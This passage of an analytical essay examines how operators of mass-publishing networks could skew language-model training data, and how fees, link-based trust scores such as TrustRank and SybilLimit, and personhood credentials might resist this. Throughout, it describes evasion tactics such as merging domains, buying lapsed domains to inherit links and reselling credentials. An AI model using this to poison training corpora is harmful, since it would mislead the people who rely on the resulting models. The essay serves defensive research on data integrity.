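The network's pages pass the filters less often because many are copies. The next table starts with fees that each cost the small publisher $100 a year, or 5 percent of its budget. The last two columns give the fee that would cost the network 10 percent of its budget, and what the small publisher would owe at that fee.

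| Basis of the fee | Fee | Network pays | Fee to take 10% of network's budget | Small publisher then pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | $100 | $15,000 (0.5%) | $2,000 | $2,000 (100% of budget) |
| Page | $0.10 | $30,000 (1%) | $1 | $1,000 (50%) |
| Admitted document | $0.50 | $7,500 (0.25%) | $20 | $4,000 (200%) |

All three fees would close the small publisher, or nearly close it, before they seriously affected the network. This is because a page fee takes a larger share of the budget from whoever publishes more pages per dollar, and the small publisher produces one page for every $2 of its budget while the network produces one for every $10. If the network used AI to produce 30 million pages for the same money, a fee of ten cents a page would consume its whole budget. Page fees can therefore limit mass publication.

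Page fees do little to protect a narrow subject. The network could publish 150 pages about biological laboratories in Armenia for $15 at the low fee, or $150 at the high one. A fact-checker would pay almost nothing to publish a single page in reply, but would be as outnumbered as without the fee.

The network would also adapt. Under a domain fee, it could merge its 150 sites into ten and pay $1,000 instead of $15,000. This would help a developer who compares domains somewhat, because the pages would look less independent. Under a page fee, the network could put several articles on each page. A fee on admitted documents is harder to avoid, because the network pays for whatever gets into the corpus. It is the worst of the three for the small publisher only because a fifth of the publisher's pages pass the filters, compared with a twentieth of the network's. If the network's pages passed as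 often, this fee would be equivalent to the page fee.

### Collecting the fee

An email recipient's software can discard any message without a stamp. A crawler fetches pages that nobody sent to it, so there is no sender to require a stamp from. Common Crawl gives its archives away, and a developer who charged publishers for inclusion would have less text than a rival who did not. Domain sellers do charge publishers, but they earn more by selling more names.

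Hash stamps would not require a collector. A publisher's computer could make a stamp from a page's text and address, and any developer could check it years later with one hash. The stamp would show that someone had used computing time on the page, but a network with specialised hardware could make stamps far more easily than a person with an old laptop.

Either form of payment relies on honest publishers wanting to be in the corpus. People who send email want it to arrive, but many publishers block AI crawlers, and most writers get nothing when a model learns from their work. An operator who wants to change what models learn has a reason to pay. A fee could therefore raise the proportion of text from people trying to influence the model.

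Developers could not charge for old text. Many people who wrote pages in 2013 can no longer be found, and a stamp made today would not show what it took to write a page then. If developers left old text out, they would lose most of the archive. If they exempted only copies that a crawler had saved before the fee began, a network could not add to them afterwards, since buying an old domain doesn't change a copy saved in 2013. The exemption would not show whether the old text was honest, and it would not help with any later event.

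The authors most likely to disappear would be those who earn nothing from writing: hobbyists, volunteers, people in poor countries and people who cannot safely pay in their own name. The loss would probably be worst in languages with little text. State media's share, already much higher in some of those languages, would rise further if independent writers dropped out while governments paid. A discount for small publishers would help these writers, but the network could also claim it by presenting itself as 150 small publishers.

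## The record of trust graphs

A network that poses as 150 small publishers can claim 150 discounts, but it may struggle to get 150 real publishers to link to its sites. Trust graphs rely on this difference. An attacker can create Sybils with almost no effort or money and link them to each other, but honest participants decide whether to link to them. If they seldom do, the number of these links, called attack edges, should limit what the attacker gains, however many Sybils there are.

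Suppose a club has 100 honest members, each of whom has exchanged links with ten others. One of them, Ana, also exchanges a link with Max, who has invented 1,000 identities that all link to him and to each other. These Sybils outnumber the honest members ten to one, but Ana's link to Max is the only link between the two groups. A random walk starts at a random honest member and follows a random link at each step. The honest members have 1,001 link ends, and only one leads to Max, so each step has about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching him. A walk of five steps reaches the Sybils about once in 200 tries, and Max could invent another million identities without changing those odds. The vouching system in Douceur's third lemma fails because it counts the identities that vouch and ignores this bottleneck.

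### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) turned the idea into a protocol for peer-to-peer networks without a central authority. A link in its graph means that two people know each other well, as colleagues or relatives do, and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. When one participant (the verifier) decides whether to accept another (the suspect), each traces a walk through the graph. The verifier accepts the suspect if the two walks meet.

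The walks follow what Yu and colleagues call random routes. For each link a walk might arrive by, a participant randomly chooses in advance the link it will leave by, never choosing the same exit link for two arrival links. Two walks that reach an honest participant over the same link therefore leave over the same link, and they stay together as long as they pass through honest participants. In a simulated network of a million people, the routes were about 2,000 steps long. If the stops on each route were random, two routes would share four stops on average and share none about 2 percent of the time.

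A Sybil's route has to cross an attack edge to meet a verifier's route that stays among honest participants. If there is only one attack edge, all the Sybils' routes merge there and differ only in how many of their 2,000 steps remain. The verifier accepts at most one identity for each number of remaining steps, so it accepts no more than about 2,000 Sybils per attack edge. It can also tell that they all arrived over the same link, and puts them in one group. Someone storing copies of a file can then choose one participant from each of several groups. With five attack edges, at most five groups contain Sybils, so if six copies are stored in six different groups, at least one is on an honest machine.

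At two thousand Sybils per attack edge, an attacker with 500 attack edges could match a million honest participants, and beyond about 15,000 attack edges the protocol sets no limit. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced the number of Sybils per attack edge to about ten. Each participant sends out about 10,000 routes of only ten steps, and the verifier compares just the last link of each. A route this short is unlikely to cross an attack edge. The verifier also limits how many suspects it will accept through any one of its own routes, so that the few routes that do cross can't admit many Sybils. An attacker would now need nearly 100,000 attack edges to outnumber a million honest participants.

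Methods of this kind can't do much better. Yu and colleagues proved that a protocol that relies only on how quickly random walks spread must accept at least some fixed number of Sybils per attack edge. If an attacker attaches only a few Sybils behind each attack edge, the graph looks like an honest network in which some members have each brought a few friends.

Both protocols assume that the honest part of the graph is fast-mixing, which means that a short random walk can end almost anywhere in it, almost regardless of where it started. If honest participants were poorly connected, their routes would not meet, and they would reject each other. Yu and colleagues tested this assumption on the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal, with over 900,000 users each, and on a network of 106,002 researchers linked by joint papers. Routes of 10 to 15 steps were enough, and the protocol accepted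 between 10 and 20 Sybils per attack edge. But before the test, they removed everyone with fewer than five links.

### Honest people who look like Sybils

That preparation matters a great deal. In *SoK*, a 2013 review of the field, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues repeated it on four networks, removing people with fewer than five links until everyone left had at least five.

| Network | People before | People after | Removed |
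|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 92,117 | 13,069 | 86% |
| Epinions, a product review site | 26,588 | 5,624 | 79% |
| Researchers with joint papers | 718,115 | 191,172 | 73% |
| Facebook users in New Orleans | 63,392 | 40,757 | 36% |

Alvisi and colleagues point out that the protocol in effect treats everyone it removes as a Sybil. Leaving these people in causes a different problem, because the full networks mix more slowly. *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017), a later review, concludes from several measurements that social networks may not all mix fast. Even within one network, walks from some people spread much more slowly than walks from others.

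*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes. It found that each one in effect ranks participants by how well they connect to a trusted participant, then sets a cutoff in the ranking. In a test network made of two communities with 256 members each, all four schemes ranked the trusted member's community ahead of the other, but their rankings within each community had little in common. An existing program for finding communities, not designed to catch Sybils, caught them about as well as the specialised schemes did.

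Finding the trusted member's community is enough to identify the honest participants if they all belong to it. Viswanath and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They attached 256 Sybils to a network of 512 honest members through 40 links, then gradually rearranged the honest members' links until the members formed two separate communities, keeping the total number of links the same. As the communities separated, the chance that a scheme would rank a random honest member above a random Sybil fell towards 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Eight real networks showed the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.81 between accuracy and how sharply the network divided into communities.

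An attacker can make the schemes less accurate by choosing where to link. In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, Viswanath and colleagues placed the Sybils' links close to the trusted member without adding any more. The schemes then ranked Sybils above honest members more often than not.

### Sybils with real friends

Those experiments used real networks, but the researchers added the Sybils themselves. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied 667,723 fake accounts caught by Renren, a Chinese social network with about 120 million users. Most of the fake accounts existed to advertise.

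The schemes rely on Sybils clustering behind a few attack edges. On Renren, only about 20 percent of the Sybils had any Sybil friends. The largest connected group contained 63,541 Sybils, which had 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to real users. That is about 155 attack edges per Sybil, so a limit of ten Sybils per attack edge would not have excluded any of them. Most of the links between Sybils were accidental. The attackers' software looked for popular users to befriend, and some of those were other attackers' Sybils.

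Attack edges were also easy to create. Real users accepted 26 percent of the friend requests that Sybils sent, compared with 79 percent of those from ordinary users, so an attacker needed about four requests for each attack edge. Alvisi and colleagues simulated this kind of attack on their Facebook network and tested five schemes, including one they favoured. The schemes ranked a random honest user above a random Sybil between 34 and 49 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

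Simple checks on behaviour worked much better. Yang and colleagues looked at how often an account sent friend requests, how many were accepted, and how many of the account's friends knew each other. In a test on 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 ordinary users, fixed thresholds caught 98.7 percent of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the ordinary users. Renren began using a version in August 2010 and banned about 100,000 accounts with its help over the next six months.

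Attackers can evade such checks, but doing so may make them easier for a trust graph to detect. Suppose Renren flags any account with an acceptance rate below 50 percent, and real users accept 10 percent of a Sybil's requests. A Sybil that sends 100 requests to real users gets 10 acceptances, so it needs 80 more from other Sybils to reach 50 percent (90 out of 180). It then has eight links to Sybils for every attack edge, and the Sybils form the kind of cluster that the schemes can find. Alvisi and colleagues recommend combining defences for this reason. At the 26 percent acceptance rate actually seen on Renren, however, the Sybil would need fewer than two links to other Sybils per attack edge, which is much less conspicuous.

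Alvisi and colleagues also describe Tuenti, a social network that differed from Renren. A scheme called SybilRank found large clusters of fake accounts there, with few links to real users. Both results partly reflect how the companies searched. SybilRank looks for clusters, so it finds the fake accounts that form them, and Renren's records leave out any fake accounts the company failed to catch.

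How well a trust graph works also depends on the attackers' aims. Advertisers on Renren created fake accounts to form attack edges, because only real users who became their friends would see the advertisements. Someone who publishes text for language models needs a crawler to find the pages but doesn't need human readers. Websites made for this purpose might therefore have few links from honest sites, and a trust graph might work better against them than it did on Renren.

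### PageRank and TrustRank

Links between websites have served as votes since long before SybilGuard. PageRank imagines a reader who usually follows a random link on the current page but sometimes jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's score is the share of visits it receives in the long run. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a page p as:

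r(p) = α × (sum of r(q)/ω(q) over all pages q that link to p) + (1 − α)/N

Here ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is the chance that the reader follows a link, commonly set to 0.85.

The last term gives every page a small score just for existing, which makes PageRank vulnerable to Sybils. With α at 0.85, a page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N. If it contains a single link, it adds 0.85 × 0.15/N to the score of the linked page. A thousand such pages linking to the same page add about 128/N to its score, roughly 128 times the average page's score. A group of pages built to raise another page's score this way is called a link farm, and it is a Sybil attack in which the pages are the false identities. According to *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005), the favoured page's score rises linearly with the number of pages its owner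 controls, and that number is limited by the owner's costs for domain names, hosting and labour.

TrustRank changes the last term of the PageRank formula. A person checks a small number of sites, and only the good ones receive a starting score. Every other site can get trust only through links, so a thousand new pages with no links from outside have no trust to pass on. The unequal starting scores also break the symmetry that Cheng and Friedman's theorem depends on.

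The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues give some exceptions, such as message boards where spammers post links, and useful pages that spammers publish to attract links. The method therefore reduces trust with each step away from the checked sites. It also divides a site's trust among its links, because people who link to hundreds of pages probably choose them less carefully. If one checked site has two links and another has three, and both link to the same page, that page gets 5/6 of a unit of trust (1/2 + 1/3) before any reduction for distance.

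Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista, starting from fewer than 200 good sites. They checked the results by examining over 2,000 sites by hand and concluded that the method could filter out spam from a significant fraction of the web.

TrustRank also fixes the weakness of max-flow, which could give each of 100 Sybils as high a score as the attacker. Trust that reaches a group of Sybils can circulate among them, but it loses 15 percent at every step when α is 0.85. The group's total is therefore at most (0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + ...) times the trust that arrived, or about 5.67 times. Two sites that link only to each other reach this limit, so an operator with 150 sites gets no more total trust than an operator with two.

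Suppose a developer used these scores to weight the thirteen pages in the earlier example, where five unconnected authors say A and one operator's eight sites say B. Suppose also that each author and the operator have one link from a trusted site, worth one unit of trust. Each author's site gets 0.85 units, for a total of 4.25, while the operator's sites can hold up to 5.67 in total. The table gives B's share of the weight.

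| Operator's sites | Links from trusted sites | Every page counts equally | Weighted by TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 62% | up to 57% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 99.9% | up to 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 62% | up to 73% |

The number of sites no longer matters, but the operator still gains a lot from a single link because the trust stays among its sites. If the developer could tell that the eight sites belonged together and limited the whole group to 0.85 units, B's share would drop to 17 percent. SybilGuard's groups offer one way to do this. Viswanath and colleagues similarly suggest that designers should aim for "Sybil tolerance", in which extra identities bring no extra privileges, instead of trying to detect and exclude every Sybil. That would also avoid excluding people who have good reasons for several identities, such as keeping separate accounts for work and family.

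### How link ranks shape the crawl

Links already influence what text AI developers can choose from. Common Crawl's original crawler, in use from 2008 to 2013, included a version of PageRank. The foundation later used a link graph from another project, Common Search, "to expand the crawler frontier", the list of pages a crawler knows about but has not visited. It has used harmonic centrality to set the crawler's priorities since 2017, according to Search Engine Journal. It still publishes both PageRank and harmonic centrality ranks. Its *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) announces a tool that shows how any domain's rank has changed over time.

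Harmonic centrality has no trusted starting point, so it is not a trust score. A domain's score is the sum of 1/d over every other domain, where d is the fewest links needed to get from that other domain to the one being scored. Suppose 100 million domains can each reach a large reference site in three links. The reference site then scores about 33 million. If it links to a new domain, the others can reach that domain in four links, which gives it a score of 25 million. Direct links from 150 obscure domains would add only 150 points. Sybils can therefore do little to raise each other's scores without a link from a central site.

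But closeness is not divided among a domain's links, as trust is in TrustRank. If the new domain links to 150 others, each of them is five links away from the 100 million and scores 20 million, so one attack edge can raise the scores of the whole group. How much extra crawling the group would get depends on how the crawler converts ranks into page counts and on any other checks Common Crawl applies.

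A higher rank also matters less by the end of a pipeline like Olmo's, which keeps only one capture of each page and ignores links. A domain that the crawler visits more often benefits mainly because more of its distinct pages are saved. Link ranks probably have more influence on FineWeb, where repeated captures can remain, though neither team measured this.

Common Crawl argues in one of its posts that spam should not affect uses such as language processing if it makes up a very small percentage of all documents. This is reasonable for a model's general ability, but less so for its answers on subjects that few people write about.

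### Choosing where trust starts

A developer building a real trust graph would have to choose the starting sites, and the choice would favour some parts of the web over others. Alvisi and colleagues avoid this problem in social networks by ranking accounts separately for each user. They prefer a personalised form of PageRank, in which every walk keeps returning to one honest user. This produces a list of accounts that the user can trust, mostly from their own community. A training corpus can't work this way, because people from many communities will use the same model.

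Starting from several sites would help. Viswanath and colleagues suggest giving a scheme at least one participant in each community who is known to be honest or dishonest. *Topical TrustRank* includes topics in its calculation, and a developer could similarly choose starting sites for each language and subject. But whoever chooses the sites has to know every community well enough to do so, and on disputed subjects the choice may largely determine which side's text gets into the training data.

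More starting sites also mean more chances to pick a bad one. Alvisi and colleagues warn that walks from an honest participant who is directly connected to Sybils may concentrate on a few of them and push them to the top of the combined ranking. Wikipedia would be an obvious starting site, but some of its pages link to the Pravda network. TrustRank, unlike harmonic centrality, would reduce the damage by dividing Wikipedia's trust among its huge number of outgoing links, so that each carried very little.

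### Isolated authors and small languages

Filtering training text by links between sites would hurt honest sites with few links most. In Common Crawl's graph of domains from autumn 2017, only 33 percent of domains belonged to the largest group in which every domain can reach every other by following links. Sixty percent had no outgoing links in the graph, so they could receive trust but not pass it on, though the crawler may have missed links from some of them. If a developer required each site to have five links from other sites, as SybilLimit's preparation requires five links for each person, the corpus would lose many sites run by hobbyists and local groups along with the Sybils.

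Languages are much like the separate communities in Viswanath and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a small language has 2,000 honest sites that link only to each other, and an operator has 150 Sybil sites that do the same. Twenty equally valuable links lead from trusted sites into each group. TrustRank gives the two groups the same total trust, so the average honest site gets less than a tenth as much as the average Sybil. Any threshold high enough to exclude the Sybils would probably exclude the language too.

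A developer could choose starting sites within the language, which would quickly separate the two groups in this example. But the best-connected sites in a small language may belong to a government. Starting a trust graph from prominent Uyghur sites could increase state media's already large share of Uyghur text. The graph would still be working as designed, since state outlets are not Sybils.

### Links that outlast their meaning

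A link points to a domain name and stays in place when the name gets a new owner. In SybilLimit's model, when an attacker takes over an honest participant's account, that participant counts as a Sybil from then on, and all their links to honest people become attack edges. Buying a domain has much the same effect. If 300 sites linked to a local newspaper before it closed, an attacker who buys its domain name gets 300 attack edges.

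Developers could defend against this by matching each page to a link graph from when the crawler saved it, and by cutting a domain's trust after a change of owner. The newspaper's old articles would keep their trust, and the buyer would start with none. A lapsed registration usually leaves a trace in public records, but a private sale may not. The rule would also penalise honest buyers, such as a charity that takes over a community website.

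A link on the web is also a weaker sign of trust than a link in SybilGuard's graph, which stands for close personal trust. A fact-checker may link to a false story to refute it, and a historian may link to propaganda as a source. Both links raise the rank of the linked page. Some publishers link to a site because its owner paid them. People can endorse a page by sending it to friends privately, which leaves no link for a crawler to count.

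The ranks give people a new reason to collect links. Common Crawl reports that search marketers now study its link data to find out why AI systems recommend certain domains so often. If marketers believe that a higher rank leads to more recommendations, they will try to raise it, and the rank will become a less reliable measure of what disinterested publishers think.

The checks that worked on Renren have no close equivalent in a web archive. Renren could see that real users had turned down three quarters of a Sybil's friend requests, but a crawler records only the links that publishers added. An operator who asks 10,000 publishers for a link and gets 100 looks the same as an author whom 100 publishers linked to without being asked.

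A graph of domains also can't distinguish between authors on the same site. If a developer weighted documents by their domain's trust, a reader's comment on a respected newspaper's site would count as much as the newspaper's own reporting.

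## The record of binding text to a verified author

Identity binding ties each identity to one verified person or organisation by requiring proof from authors, whereas a trust graph uses links to infer who should be included in a corpus. The proof may show that a text comes from the holder of a particular key or domain, that its author is human, or that this person is not already counted under another name. Only the last of these stops a Sybil attack.

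*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission received nearly 18 million comments from bots in 2017, when it asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules. The commission would have learned little by checking that each comment came from a working email address, because one party can have thousands of addresses. A reliable test for humans would have stopped the bots, but not a person who typed fifty comments under fifty names. To stop that person, the commission would have had to recognise that all fifty comments had the same author.

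### Certificates and signed content

Before a website can offer secure connections, an outside organisation checks that the applicant controls the domain and signs a certificate confirming this. Visitors can then be sure they have reached the right domain, but an operator with 150 domains can get 150 valid certificates. The certificate also protects only the connection and leaves no signature on the text, so a developer who downloads a saved page from Common Crawl has to trust Common Crawl about where it came from.

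C2PA, a technical standard for recording the origin of media, attaches a signed record to the content itself. A camera app that follows it can sign a photograph when taking it, and anyone can later check whether the file has changed. A separate group has added a way for creators to include their identity in the record. Adler and colleagues suggest adding evidence that the creator is a real person. But some websites remove these records from images by default to protect users' privacy, and web text would probably lose them too, because pipelines like Olmo's keep only a page's readable words.

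Both methods help against impersonation. If a statistics office signs its figures, nobody else can pass off false figures as the office's own. But neither method helps to count authors, because one party can hold any number of keys.

### Proving that an author is one person

An organisation that issues one credential per person needs a way to recognise people who come back for another. It can rely on official documents, such as passports or tax numbers. Many passports contain a chip with signed data, which makes them hard to forge, but a person with two nationalities may have two passports.

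An issuer can also measure people's bodies. World ID, the largest scheme of this kind, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and checks whether the same person has enrolled before. Almost everyone has an iris or fingerprint to measure, but the issuer must make sure nobody has tampered with the devices.

A third possibility is for people to vouch for each other. According to Adler and colleagues, this works better for showing that someone exists than that they have only one credential, because a person with two separate circles of friends may get a credential through each. Some schemes start from "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person and each receives one token. If all the parties are held at the same time, nobody can attend two. This is one of the few practical versions of the simultaneous test in Douceur's second lemma.

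### How a personhood credential works

An issuer that checked everyone's passport could end up with a record of what they all did online. To prevent this, Adler and colleagues require that nobody be able to trace the holder of a personhood credential from one service to another, even if the services and the issuer share their records. They also require each issuer to give a person at most one credential, and they sketch a way to meet both requirements with existing cryptography.

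Suppose Nadia applies to an issuer that accepts passports. Her phone creates a private key and a matching public key. The issuer checks her passport, marks its number as used, and lets her add one public key to a published list. It doesn't record which key is hers. If she returns with the same passport, the issuer turns her away.

Nadia then joins a forum that admits only credential holders. If she showed her public key, other services could recognise her by it. Her phone instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows a private key matching some public key on the list and reveals nothing else. If the list has a million keys, the forum learns only that she is one of a million people.

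So far nothing stops her from joining twice. Her phone therefore also computes a number called a nullifier, for example like this:

nullifier = H(private key, name of the service)

H is a hash function, which nobody can practically reverse. The proof also covers the nullifier, so Nadia can't make one up. If she tries to open a second account, her phone has to produce the same number, and the forum rejects it. A dating site has a different service name, so her nullifier there is different too, and nobody can match the two.

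If Nadia loses the phone that holds her key, an issuer that doesn't know which key is hers can't cancel it. If the issuer lets her add another, she may have two, and if it refuses, she has none. Adler and colleagues suggest giving credentials short lifespans, so that she only has to wait for the old one to expire. But in this simple version, a new key produces new nullifiers. A forum that had banned Nadia would treat her as a newcomer, and ten years of her posts, signed with yearly keys, could appear to come from ten people. Renewing the same key would avoid this.

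Adler and colleagues also want several credential issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who can take part. A person with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts on a site that accepts all three. They consider this tolerable, since three accounts are much less useful for deception than a hundred.

An issuer can also cheat by adding keys for people who don't exist. The privacy that protects Nadia would make the fake keys hard to spot, though outside audits would help. The risk matters especially for political text, because governments are among the most likely issuers and some already run propaganda networks.

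### Uptake and resale

World is by far the largest of these schemes. Eightco (2026), a company that invests in World's cryptocurrency, reported in July 2026 that more than 39 million people had joined the network and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them, or about one person in 450 worldwide. Holders had used their credentials over 475 million times. In September 2025, Eightco (2025) had reported 16.9 million verified people and announced a goal of 100 million within a year, but the total rose by little more than a million over the next ten months.

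Businesses have shown more interest. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) lists Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder among the companies adding World ID to their services, and *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes new tools for banks. These services check callers, signatories, customers and dating profiles, but they don't attach credentials to web pages.

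A World ID doesn't always show that its holder is unique. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* made this point in 2025, and in the 2026 figures, members without an Orb scan still outnumber those with one. Each company that uses World ID chooses the level of verification it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), so a developer would need to know which level each site had chosen.

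People began selling Worldcoin credentials before the project launched. In May 2023, The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* reported prices as low as $30. The company acknowledged the problem and announced countermeasures. Gizmodo reported that buyers in China were getting verified World IDs from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. The company said the sellers had handed over their IDs, not their iris scans. The Orb had worked correctly in these cases, since each credential was issued to a different person, but one buyer could control many of them.

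At $30 each, 150 credentials would cost $4,500. That is 300 times the price of 150 British phone codes, but only 0.15 percent of the budget of the hypothetical state-funded network in the earlier example. Adler and colleagues argue that a limit of one per person makes credentials scarcer and gives people more to lose by selling theirs. Both effects should grow as more services require credentials. But a holder can also open an account with the credential and hand over only the account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this in bulk wherever a service doesn't limit the number of accounts per credential.

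Thai authorities found a similar trade. Biometric Update reported that the head of the country's data protection committee described a scheme that hired people to scan their irises for coins that others would use. The committee ordered World's developer, Tools for Humanity, to stop scanning and delete the iris data of 1.2 million people. The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* lists earlier bans in Brazil, the Philippines, Indonesia and Kenya, though governments have since lifted some of the restrictions on World.

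The committee objected that people had not consented freely, because the company paid them in cryptocurrency. According to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand orders halt to iris-scan crypto scheme, deletes 1.2m biometric records*, the company said that the scans only verified that people were human, but the committee suspected that the system was also identifying them, because it refused to scan anyone twice. The scheme works against Sybils because it refuses repeat scans, and a company can't refuse them without keeping some information that distinguishes each person from everyone else, even if it never learns their names.

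### One person on 150 websites

Even a credential that nobody could sell would not be enough to count authors across the web. Suppose 150 forums each allow one account per credential, and an operator uses a single credential to open an account on every forum, without breaking any rules. To protect privacy, as Adler and colleagues intended, each forum receives a different nullifier. A developer who collects text from all the forums would therefore count the operator as 150 verified people.

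The developer could ask authors to add a nullifier based on the name of the corpus instead of the forum. Each author's posts would then all carry the same number, so the developer could treat the operator's posts as coming from one person. But anyone who saw the numbers could also connect Nadia's posts about an illness to her gardening blog, which might reveal who she is.

A separate nullifier for each subject would be a compromise. All of the operator's pages about a certain bridge would have the same number, and Nadia's posts about illness and gardening would have different ones. However, somebody would have to define the subjects in advance, and an operator could try to file the same claim under several of them. The work described here does not include a test of such a scheme.

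### Training on text with its source attached

A developer who knew which pages shared an author could limit that author's influence before training, or add a label to each text for the model to learn from. Researchers have tried labeling texts by domain and by document rather than by verified author.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put a domain name such as en.wikipedia.org at the start of each document for the first 90 percent of training. They left the names out of the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. The table gives average scores on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning for models with 1.6 billion weights.

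| Label on each document | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| None | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Domain name | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Topic, chosen by another model | 160 billion | 56.6 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 160 billion | 56.2 |

With domain names, the model did as well as one trained on 50% more text. The gain is only one point, and each score comes from a single training run, but labels also helped models of other sizes and models trained on other corpora.

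The random strings worked just as well as the real names, even though they showed only which documents came from the same domain. A nullifier is also a meaningless string that stays the same for one author, so a developer might get the same benefit by labelling text with nullifiers, without learning who the authors are. But topics worked almost as well, so the benefit may have little to do with learning which sources to trust.

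When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before the questions in a common-sense test, the model got 60.9 percent right, compared with 53.6 percent after the address of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped. A model that responds to how a name sounds might give undeserved weight to a new site with a respectable name. The experiment didn't test this, because the invented addresses appeared only before test questions, not on false training text.

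In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to name the document from which it had learned a fact. They further trained a 1.1-billion-weight model on 100,000 documents about invented people and gave each document its own identifier. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach the model to cite sources, and tested it on the other half. When it answered correctly, its first choice of source was right 47.3 percent of the time, compared with 39.8 percent when the identifiers were random numbers.

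A single identifier at the start or end of a document hardly worked. Repeating it after every sentence worked best, but increased the number of tokens by about 80 percent. One identifier at the end was enough only if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before giving its source.

Labels may have other drawbacks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse at working out the hidden structure of a text from a short prompt, but caught up when prompts were longer.

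None of these experiments tested resistance to manipulation. Gao and colleagues measured general ability and offensive output. In Khalifa and colleagues' data, each fact appeared in only one document, so no two sources disagreed. The earlier experiments with source tags included conflicting sources, but they varied how reliable a source was, not how many names it used.

Labels alone may not help. If the operator's eight pages in the running example all had the same label, an ideal model would learn that this source always gives B as the answer. But it would still assign B a probability of 62 percent when a question came without a label, unless training rewarded it for discounting repeated sources. A developer who wants the eight pages to count as one can achieve this more reliably by limiting the author's weight before training, which would reduce that probability to 17 percent.

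### Authors without credentials

Limiting each author's weight works only if honest authors have credentials too. Suppose the developer gives each credential one vote and leaves out unsigned pages. The table shows B's share if all five authors who say A have credentials, and if only one does.

| Operator's credentials | All five A authors verified | One A author verified |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 50% |
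| Three, one from each issuer | 38% | 75% |
| Eight, seven of them bought | 62% | 89% |

B had 62 percent without any credentials. If most honest authors are missing, an operator with three credentials does better than before, and the seven extra credentials would cost $210 at $30 each. At World's current level of uptake, the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen people had passed an Orb scan would be about 1 percent.

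Some people could not get credentials even if they wanted them. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. Several issuers with different methods would reach more people, but each new issuer also lets an operator get another credential. Hostile governments could deny credentials to dissidents, and a developer who ignored unsigned text would then unknowingly exclude those dissidents' writing from the training data.

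Others would stay away by choice. A person who writes about an abusive employer may not trust a promise of privacy that rests on cryptography they can't check. Some caution would be reasonable, because websites can still track people through their browsers, and writing style can identify an author. The usual reply is to make credentials optional, though Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers may discount people who don't verify themselves. A developer who gave more weight to signed text would automatically discount them too.

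Signatures, like fees, come too late for pages already in the archives, and an operator could falsely claim to have written old pages whose authors have died. A developer could keep all the unsigned text, so that nobody is excluded, and check it against new signed text. If B appeared on 90 percent of unsigned pages but 90 percent of verified authors wrote A, the developer would have reason to investigate. The difference might have an innocent cause, because the verified authors would not be a representative sample.

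Sam Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Tools for Humanity, so a leading model developer already has ties to the largest issuer of these credentials. If developers gave signed text more weight in training, those companies could influence both who is verified as a person and how much that person's writing affects a model.

### Institutions, false claims and AI text

One vote per person suits opinions better than facts. A statistics office may survey thousands of households before it publishes a figure, but it isn't a person. If an official signed the figure, it would count the same as a blogger's guess. A developer could accept certificates from organisations too, but in some countries an operator might then register 150 companies as easily as it now registers 150 domains.

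Institutions can also get many real people to repeat one message. If the journalists behind the scripted Chinese newspaper articles had each signed with a credential, a developer would have correctly counted them as separate authors, even though they were repeating the government's text.

A credential also doesn't show that its holder wrote a text. According to Lawfare, it is rarely possible to tell from ordinary text whether a person, a model or both produced it. Nadia could sign a thousand articles that a chatbot had written. Adler and colleagues accept that verified people will lie and use AI, but reply that each will do so as one person. That is a good reply where the number of voices matters, but it doesn't help on an obscure subject where a single page supplies all the text.

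Binding text to a verified author also gives the author something to lose. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on LessWrong by TsviBT, argues that people who make a claim in public stake some of their reputation on it. Others remember who turned out to be right, and on which subjects, and can ask the author how they know. Nobody stakes their reputation on a chatbot's text in this way, so the essay holds that people shouldn't publish it as their own. That seems too strict for someone who has checked every sentence and is willing to answer for it. The essay does allow that its objection weakens the more a person changes the text.

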